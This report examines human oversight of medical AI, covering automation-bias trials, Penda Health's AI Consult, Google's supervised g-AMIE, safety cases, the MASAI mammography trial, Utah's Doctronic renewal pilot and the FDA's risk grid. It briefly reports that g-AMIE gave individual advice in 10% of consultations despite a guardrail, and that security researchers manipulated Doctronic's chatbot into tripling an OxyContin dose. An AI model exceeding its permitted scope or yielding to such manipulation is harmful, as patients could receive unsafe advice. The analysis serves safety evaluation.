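Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *o* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. The first reviewer in the table is the one just described. The others rely too heavily on the AI, overrule it when it is right, or do both.

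| Reviewer | AI errors left | Errors added | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, spoils no correct outputs | 20 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Catches 30%, spoils no correct outputs | 35 | 0 | 3.5% |
| Catches 60%, spoils 2% of correct outputs | 20 | 19 | 3.9% |
| Catches 30%, spoils 2% of correct outputs | 35 | 19 | 5.4% |

The last reviewer makes the results worse than the AI's own 5%. Because correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones, even a low rate of mistaken overrides adds up. Review reduces the number of errors only if

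$$o < \frac{ec}{1-e}$$

For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, this limit is 3.2%. If a better AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, the limit falls to 0.6%, so a hospital that upgrades its software may turn a useful review into a harmful one. But the calculation counts all errors equally, and a reviewer who stops fatal errors while adding trivial ones may still be worth having.

Careful reviewers can still catch only about 60% of errors. To catch an error, a clinician must see it in time, recognise it and act on it. If each step has an 84% chance of success, clinicians catch only about 59% of errors.

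Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to medical devices from August 2028, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so its effect will depend on what evidence of effective oversight the authorities accept.

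### Recognising a wrong answer

Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

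In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they were right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

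The trial had no group that worked without AI. Some of the gap may therefore come from lacking good advice rather than being misled by bad advice, so the gap may overstate automation bias. On the other hand, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong, far more than most products would produce. Doctors who meet an error in one case out of 20 may check less carefully than doctors in the trial.

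Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). They gave six cases to 72 doctors who had been trained in AI. The cases came with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

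This is encouraging, but the trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. Researchers had also planted the errors. If the rating models share an error, as models in Wind and colleagues' study often did, a green light could make a doctor more confident in a mistake. The traffic light should therefore also be tested on errors that models make on their own.

### Unsafe advice in intensive care

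In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested reviewers in a more realistic setting, a mock hospital ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. There, 38 intensive care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. The doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation and chose again. They believed the advice came from an AI, but the researchers had written it, and two of the six recommendations called for extreme under- or overdoses. The doctors then said whether they would stop each recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically.

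The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping it. A senior colleague, if available, would probably have stopped the dose.

If the same rates applied to 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them unsafe, doctors would stop about 42 of the unsafe ones, let eight through and stop 276 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation may be reasonable, since doctors disagree about the best doses in sepsis and the doctor's own choice might be just as good. But if the AI's doses were better on average, which is the reason for using such a system, many patients would lose that benefit.

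The 83% figure is probably optimistic, because the errors were extreme and the doctors were under no time pressure. The doctors had also chosen a dose before they saw the AI's advice, which gave them something to compare it with. This is a reason to try screens that hide the AI's answer at first, although the study did not test whether such screens help.

In one unsafe case per doctor, an actor playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Most doctors stood by their decision, but two, both junior, agreed to let through an unsafe recommendation they had stopped. A real consultant or a hospital policy might be harder to resist than an actor.

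Developers often hope that explanations will help clinicians recognise errors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the eye movements of 19 of the doctors. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but did not clearly pay more attention to the explanations. Festor and colleagues add that the doctors did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor more often either.

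This is weak evidence against explanations in general. The sample was small, and each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them more closely might not have exposed the error. A more useful finding is that doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they looked at it. A developer who asks clinicians whether they like the explanations will not learn whether they use them to catch mistakes.

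### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also get worse at catching errors over time if using the AI weakens the skills they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software was on for some days and off for others, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

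| | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the software and became less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping.

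The fall in detection may have other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Detection fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The researchers acknowledge these possibilities. They also found no significant change in the detection of advanced adenomas or cancers.

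The results with AI on are another reason for caution. Examinations with AI found slightly fewer adenomas than before, although the difference was not statistically significant. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points, so if the doctors had only become worse at working without it, examinations with AI should have found at least as many adenomas as before. Either the doctors also searched less carefully with AI on, or something else lowered detection in the second period.

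Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI. Until such trials have results, the study is a good reason to monitor doctors' skills, but it does not establish that AI caused them to decline. A hospital could switch the software off on randomly chosen days, as these centres did, and track what its doctors find. Those days would also give doctors practice for when the software fails or abstains.

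### A doctor who approves the advice

Google designed a version of its medical chatbot AMIE to work under a doctor's supervision. This version, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. A second AI agent checks every message and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or recommendation. The system then drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A doctor reads these alongside the full conversation, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

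In this design, the doctor makes a decision before the patient hears any advice and does not need to have attended the interview. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which actors played patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, g-AMIE, an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant separately interviewed the patient, all under the same rule against giving advice. The supervising doctors did not know who had conducted each interview.

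In automated scoring, g-AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Supervision took about 40% less of a doctor's time than full consultations by text had taken in an earlier study. But the supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four scenarios (6.7%) and made them worse in 13 (21.7%).

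The edits may have been more useful than those figures suggest. Supervisors often added advice to seek more urgent care, which could matter more to a patient than a better list of diagnoses. They also shortened g-AMIE's notes, sometimes by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, and the doctors who rated the notes may have given the shorter ones lower scores as a result. The supervisors were new to the method, and Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Still, independent doctors rated the supervisors' final decisions favourably in only half of the g-AMIE cases.

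A supervisor reading the note also has difficulty noticing questions that the interview left out. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, more than either group of clinicians did. It also gave some individual advice in 10% of consultations, even though an agent was supposed to prevent this.

This design can also delay urgent care. The study's definition of medical advice includes referrals and other interventions, so the system might not be allowed to tell someone with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance. A product built this way would need a fixed emergency message that it can show without waiting for a doctor.

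### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, reverses the roles. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see the patient and write the notes, and AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, looks for mistakes. A green tick means the tool has found no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician for a likely serious error, and the clinician must acknowledge it but can keep the original decision.

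*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how much of the work on Penda's tool went into timing. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and retracting it was awkward. The tool now runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis. Penda chose a fast model over slower ones that reason better, and when alerts began to arrive late, it rewrote the software to bring the average wait below three seconds.

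Penda also had to limit alerts. In early tests, the tool interrupted clinicians too often about missing details in a patient's history, so Penda relaxed the rule for those alerts. Penda kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature, which clinicians need to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

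Clinicians' willingness to act on a warning depended on management as well as on the design of the screen. In the first month, 35% to 40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then coached its staff, appointed experienced colleagues to help, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not.

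The clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among those who used it, but did not fall in the other group. The opposite happened in Poland, perhaps because Penda's clinicians had to reach their own decision before receiving feedback. But nobody tested them with the tool switched off, and they may partly have learned to write notes that did not trigger a red response.

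A green tick could be falsely reassuring. The doctors who rated the notes found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. The exact figures are uncertain because the raters often disagreed, but a clinician should still not read green as approval.

The raters saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping rather than care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test at two Nigerian clinics. Doctors there examined and treated the same patients as the health workers, then judged the workers' plans without knowing which ones a language model had helped to revise.

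Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a later randomised trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, and the trial could not show whether there was a small one. It found no sign of harm to patients, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

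Experts judged that the tool improved the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so the main weakness was that clinicians did not act on good advice. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may explain part of the difference.

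The control group may also have performed better than usual, because the earlier study ended only four days before the trial began and some control clinicians may have kept habits they had learned from the tool. Fourteen days would also be too short to capture every benefit. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Penda clinician who credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a child's illness. She would otherwise have sent the child home, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

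### Who answers for an error

If a product depends on a reviewer, somebody has to decide who is responsible for errors the reviewer misses. The hospital and doctor groups that want the FDA to hold developers responsible argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, Vaidya reported in October 2026. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight.

Others put more weight on the clinician's control. Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, want the supervising doctor to remain accountable for the diagnosis and treatment plan. AI Consult also leaves every final decision to the clinician. This makes sense because a clinician can examine the patient and ask about things the software has no data on. A clinician with no responsibility for the result would also have less reason to check it.

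Both sides have an interest in who is held responsible, because that party may have to pay damages. But the studies above make it hard to defend holding the reviewer solely responsible. If trained doctors miss more than a third of a system's errors under test conditions, the developer can expect similar misses in use and has to design for them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements in which a person takes the blame for a machine they had little power to control.

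Liability rules also affect how clinicians review AI advice. If courts blame clinicians only for following bad advice, a clinician's safest course is to reject any advice they doubt, including the good advice that Penda's clinicians already tended to disregard. If courts blame them mainly for departing from the AI's advice, clinicians will approve too much of it. Courts should instead judge whether a clinician's decision was reasonable given the information and time they had.

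Developers could then be responsible for the quality and timing of the advice, and for testing how many errors clinicians catch and how much correct advice they overturn. Hospitals would be responsible for giving reviewers enough time, training and authority. If a hospital allows 30 seconds for a review that took five minutes in the developer's test, it should not blame the doctor for the errors that get through.

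## Evidence of safety before release

Before a hospital uses a medical AI product, it needs good reason to believe that the product's limits, referrals and reviews will protect its own patients. This requires both test results and an explanation of why good results on past cases should hold for the next patient. A safety case sets out that explanation and the evidence so people outside the design team can look for weak points.

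### Building a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim that a system is safe for one use in one setting. Its argument divides that claim into smaller ones and gives the reasons they are enough to establish it. Evidence, such as test results or design records, supports each smaller claim. A good safety case also lists the ways a claim could be false despite the evidence.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil companies followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the high-rise housing sector after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it meets that goal. This suits new technologies, for which detailed rules soon go out of date.

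Suppose six general practices want a chatbot to sort appointment requests, which their receptionists do now. The chatbot sends patients to emergency care, offers them a same-day appointment or puts them on a routine list. A nurse reads the routine list every two hours. The practices claim that fewer adults with urgent problems will be left on the routine list than are now. The evidence in the table is invented.

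| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recognises listed warning signs, such as crushing chest pain. | A fixed rule, separate from the language model, passed every test. | Patients may use words the rule does not cover. |
| It rarely rates any other urgent problem as routine. | It missed none of 3,000 past urgent requests. | Almost all were in fluent English. |
| The nurse catches most of its misses. | Nurses caught 60% of planted errors. | They knew it was a test. |
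| Requests reach a person if the chatbot fails. | Staff switched it off on two afternoons and lost no requests. | Nobody tried this on a busy Monday morning. |

The argument is that an urgent request can be missed only if the chatbot misjudges it and the nurse then overlooks it, or if the chatbot fails and nobody receives it. If there is a third way, the safety case is incomplete, however good the evidence in the table is.

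The practices can also work out how much a doubt matters. Suppose receptionists currently misjudge 20 of the 1,000 urgent requests a year, and 100 of the 1,000 come from people who write little English. If the chatbot missed 10% of those 100 requests and no others, the nurse would catch six and leave four on the routine list. The overall claim would still hold, since four is far fewer than 20. But if receptionists do equally well with everyone, they misjudge only about two of those 100 requests, so these patients would be worse off with the chatbot.

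People often attach evidence directly to a claim without an argument linking the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for doing this with the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. In the chatbot's case, the 3,000 past requests support the second claim only if the doctors who labelled them urgent were right and future patients will write in a similar way.

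Writing a safety case can also become a formality. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 warned of this danger. Habli and colleagues acknowledge another criticism, made by Leveson among others, that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. Industries have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible. The company that writes the case usually wants the product approved, so a hospital should ask someone with no stake in the product to try to refute the case.

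### The NHS standards

In England, the NHS divides the work between the manufacturer of a health IT system, under the standard DCB0129, and the organisation that deploys and uses it, under DCB0160. Both must appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a log of hazards and write a safety case report. This division makes sense for the chatbot because its manufacturer can test the model, but only the practices know whether a nurse reads the list every two hours.

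Neither standard sets a maximum error rate, and no national body has to approve the reports before a product goes into use. Much therefore depends on the safety officers, who usually work for the organisation whose product or service they assess.

The 2018 versions of the standards were not designed with generative AI in mind, and NHS England later began a review of both. Meanwhile, its April 2025 guidance on AI tools that write up consultations told suppliers and NHS organisations to follow the standards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government apply such standards directly to IT suppliers. Earlier law placed the duty on health and care organisations, which had to pass it on to suppliers through their contracts.

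### Safety cases for general-purpose models

A safety case for a chatbot built on a foundation model has to cover the model as well as the clinic. Habli and colleagues at the University of York propose four connected arguments for such a case. The first covers ethics, including who bears the risks and who benefits. The second covers the whole system, including its staff and backup procedures. The third covers models trained for a specific purpose and uses AMLAS, the York method for deriving a model's requirements from hazards. The fourth covers general-purpose models and draws on capability tests, independent audits and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour.

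This proposal is called the BIG argument, for balanced, integrated and grounded. In the chatbot example, the ethics argument would have to address the patients who write little English. A safety argument based on the total number of misjudged requests could overlook them. The proposal uses examples to sketch how the parts fit together, and it doesn't include evidence that products built this way harm fewer people.

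Developers of the most capable AI models have also begun to use safety cases, mainly for catastrophic risks such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that these cases concentrate on the moment of release. Developers typically argue that a model is safe to deploy because tests have not found dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers test engines, for example against bird strikes, but also rely on the decisions they made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to provide similar evidence from a model's whole life cycle, from the choice of architecture and training methods to retirement.

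They concede that some of the work they criticise mentions earlier stages, but say it gives little detail. Habli is an author of both papers, so the criticism and the York proposal are not independent. The comparison with engines makes the task look easier than it is. Engineers can usually explain from physics why a design decision makes an engine safer, but AI developers often can't tell which training decision made a model behave well. A record of careful development is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for an engine. Developers still need that record, because tests alone can't establish that a failure is very rare.

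### How many tests a claim needs

The calculation that gave 149 slides for the prostate software works for any failure rate. If the chatbot wrongly rates a share *p* of urgent requests as routine, and a test on *n* independent requests finds no mistakes, developers can find the 95% upper bound on *p* by solving

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

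The 3,000 requests in the safety case therefore support the claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. The next table gives the approximate number of cases needed to support other claims, including when there are one or two failures.

| Claimed failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
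| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A case counts only if it is of the kind named in the claim. If 2% of requests are urgent, the practices would have to go through 1.5 million requests to find 30,000 urgent ones.

After developers fix the failures they find, they also need to test the product on new cases. They have now adapted it to the old cases, so passing those again isn't independent evidence that it is safe.

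The bound assumes that the cases are independent, which they often are not. Most of the emergencies that ChatGPT Health underrated, for example, were versions of one asthma attack. If developers write *k* versions of each scenario, and *ρ* measures how strongly the results for versions of one scenario agree (from 0 to 1), the number of independent cases is roughly

$$n_{effective} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

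A test with 100 versions of each of 300 scenarios contains 30,000 cases. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 594 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. If all versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, the 30,000 cases are equivalent to 300. A test can also miss failures because of grading errors. If an AI grader makes the same mistake as the chatbot, it will mark a dangerous answer as correct, however many cases the test includes.

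The bound also assumes that future patients will resemble those in the test. Suppose 300 of 30,000 clean cases came from people over 85. For this group alone, the test can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, however many younger people it includes. In a town where people over 85 send a fifth of the urgent requests, a 1% failure rate among them would mean failures in 0.2% of all urgent requests, 20 times the claimed maximum.

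Some failure rates are too low to confirm by testing in practice. To show the rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> that the National Academies cite for critical software, a developer would need three billion test cases without a failure. A product that needs such reliability has to get it from parts simple enough to verify, such as a limiter on an insulin pump.

### From benchmarks to randomised trials

Developers can gather evidence in stages. Each stage exposes patients to more risk than the one before and lets developers answer questions they could not answer earlier.

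A benchmark is the cheapest stage of testing and harms nobody. It can include hundreds of examples of an emergency that a clinic sees once a year. But it measures only how a product answers prepared questions, and in the tests of triage chatbots, changing the answer format alone could greatly change the results.

In a silent trial, also called shadow deployment, the product runs on real patients' data as they arrive, but staff don't see its output. The Boston hospitals collected scores from Epic's second sepsis model this way. A silent trial can reveal missing data, late results and types of patient that are new to the product. Because staff don't see the alerts, an alert can't prompt tests and treatment that would later seem to confirm it. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether clinicians would notice an alert, believe it or respond usefully.

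Silent trials can take a long time. If the six practices receive four urgent requests a day, they need more than two years to collect 3,000. A benchmark of past requests would be quicker, and a shorter silent trial could then show whether current requests resemble the past ones.

In a supervised pilot, clinicians must approve the product's output before it affects a patient. The pilot tests the product and the clinicians together, but without a comparison group it can't show whether patients do better with the product than they would have without it.

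A randomised trial provides that comparison. It is the best way to measure common outcomes, but it can miss rare harms. Suppose a product doubles the rate of a fatal error from 1 to 2 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 235,000 patients in each group. The total of 470,000 is nearly 50 times the number in the later trial at Penda Health. A product therefore still needs the hazard analysis and the benchmark of rare emergencies, even if its trial succeeds.

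### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden is one of the largest randomised trials of medical AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening that used AI.

In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. A radiologist read every mammogram, and a second radiologist also read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

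In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported the number of cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload in the MASAI study. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*. The full results also cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

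| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, and the proportion of false alarms did not rise. The trial's main aim was to show that using AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met the target but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

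Part of the gain in sensitivity may not have helped women. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all known cancers, or 338 ÷ (338 + 82) for the AI group. The AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have made the two groups nearly alike, so apart from chance, the additional 65 are cancers that the AI procedure found earlier or cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, but only earlier detection of a dangerous cancer can help a woman. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, which suggests that at least part of the gain was useful. Later screening rounds should make this clearer, since cancers found early in one round should be missing from the next.

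These results are strong evidence for the procedure the researchers tested. They do not show that software could clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, because it never did so in the trial. The trial also used only one AI product in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced. A hospital with different equipment or less experienced staff would benefit from running a silent trial before copying the procedure.

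### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has tried to move AI from supervised to independent use within one pilot. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with the company Doctronic to let AI renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a limited time so that companies can test new products under supervision.

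A patient first confirms that they are in Utah. The software retrieves their prescription history, asks the questions a doctor would ask about a renewal and, if it finds no problem, sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The pilot began with about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. The software can only continue treatments that a clinician has already chosen.

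Doctors review the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, and the software can then issue renewals in that class without waiting for approval. This staged release is sensible because the software's record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence of how well it will handle antidepressants. But even if the doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. In a class with 10,000 renewals a year, that would allow up to 120 serious errors.

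Even this assumes that the doctors notice every error. If they catch only a share *c*, the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n \times c}$$

It rises to 2% when *c* is 60%. Some harm also takes months to appear, such as kidney damage in a patient who needed a blood test before the renewal. The state could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum follow-up period as well as a minimum number of renewals.

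Doctronic also told the state that its AI had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This was useful preparation, but deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from checking whether a long-term drug is still safe. The agreement rate also doesn't show how serious the four or so disagreements were.

In early 2026 the security company Mindgard reported that its researchers had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into, among other things, tripling the recommended dose of the opioid OxyContin. They did not attack the renewal service, and Utah's list of permitted drugs, which excludes opioids, would have blocked that result there. But someone might use similar methods to obtain a permitted drug that is unsafe for them. The first 250 renewals provide almost no evidence about this danger, because nearly all of them probably came from patients who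 answered honestly. The 3/*n* bound does not apply to people who deliberately try to make the system fail.

The risk of the pilot also depends on what patients would do without it. Someone who can't get an appointment may run out of tablets, and stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous. Comparing patients in the pilot with patients who renew in the usual way would show whether the service prevents more harm than it causes.

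### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 suggests a way to decide how much evidence a generative AI device needs. It rates each of the device's functions on both how independently the function acts and how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis. A function may give information without directing anyone to act, such as a risk score for heart disease. It may give information that directs action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care. It may act under a clinician's supervision, or it may act alone.

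A function's risk depends on the medical task, not just on whether the software acts alone or only gives information. When software acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Risk also varies when software only gives information. Innolitics reports that the paper rates advice on treating poison ivy with hydrocortisone as low risk and advice on adjusting long-acting insulin as high risk.

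The FDA has not placed the invented triage chatbot or Utah's renewal service on the grid, but its criteria suggest roughly these positions.

| | Triage chatbot | Prescription renewals |
|---|---|---|
| How independently it acts | Gives information that directs action | Acts under supervision for the first 250 renewals in a class, then alone |
| A serious error | Putting a heart attack on the routine list | Renewing a drug that has become dangerous for the patient |
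| Consequence | Severe | Limited for some drugs, severe for others |

Both positions on the grid are debatable. The chatbot books appointments as well as giving advice, so it could count as taking action. The renewal service changes position when the doctors stop checking in advance, even though the software stays the same. A regulator using the grid would therefore have to assess how people oversee a system as well as the software itself.

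A manufacturer can't move a product to a lower position just by adding "talk to your doctor". The paper also treats conversations as a special difficulty, since a chat that starts with general information may end with instructions to change a dose. It considers rating patient-facing functions as more consequential because patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong.

### Testing a device like a doctor

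The FDA proposes a competency assessment before release, broadly inspired by how doctors are trained and assessed, according to its announcement. A device that accepts any question cannot be tested on every possible one, just as a doctor cannot be tested on every possible patient. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA's paper cites two studies that call generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the present rules.

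The first step is benchmarking, which corresponds to a doctor's examinations. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the manufacturer would use those that suit the device. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, gathering information, calculating doses and working equally well for different groups. Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count as a failure, as would refusing questions the device should answer. An AI agent would also have to stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

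Under the paper's proposal, the manufacturer would have to set the pass marks and methods before the test. The graders, including any AI graders, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the foundation model.

The second step is clinical confirmation, which corresponds to a doctor's supervised practice. The options, from least to most demanding, are tests on past patients' data, silent trials, consultations with actors, clinicians' assessments of real cases, and prospective studies, which may be randomised. Not every device would need a prospective study. A chatbot that explains what a blood test measures might need only the less demanding options, while the triage chatbot should probably be studied in a real clinic to show how it affects patients' waiting times.

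The comparison with doctors is imperfect because someone who passes a medical examination has usually spent years treating patients under supervision. Examiners can also reasonably assume that a person who solves difficult cases can manage simple ones, but that assumption is less reliable for language models. In the German radiology study, nearly every model made a dangerous error on one question, so a test without that question would have overstated those models' safety. The FDA's second step reduces this problem but can't remove it, for the reasons that limit any test.

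The standard for passing is also undecided. Where there is no single correct answer, the paper suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a clinician of average ability. DHInsights notes that it is unclear how an "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability when the device causes harm. That standard may also be too low for a product that repeats the same errors in thousands of clinics.

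### Objections to the proposal

The FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering varied advice. Besides the dispute over who is responsible for a device's performance, commenters raised questions about how the FDA would use the grid.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. Two companies could describe similar products differently and face different demands. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples from several medical specialties. The triage chatbot is hard to place, which suggests the request is fair.

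The Chamber also fears that if a small change in how a company describes its product greatly increased the evidence required, companies would design products to stay just below the threshold instead of making them safer. For example, a company might remove a clear instruction to call an ambulance so that its chatbot counts as merely informative. The Chamber would prefer requirements that rise gradually with risk.

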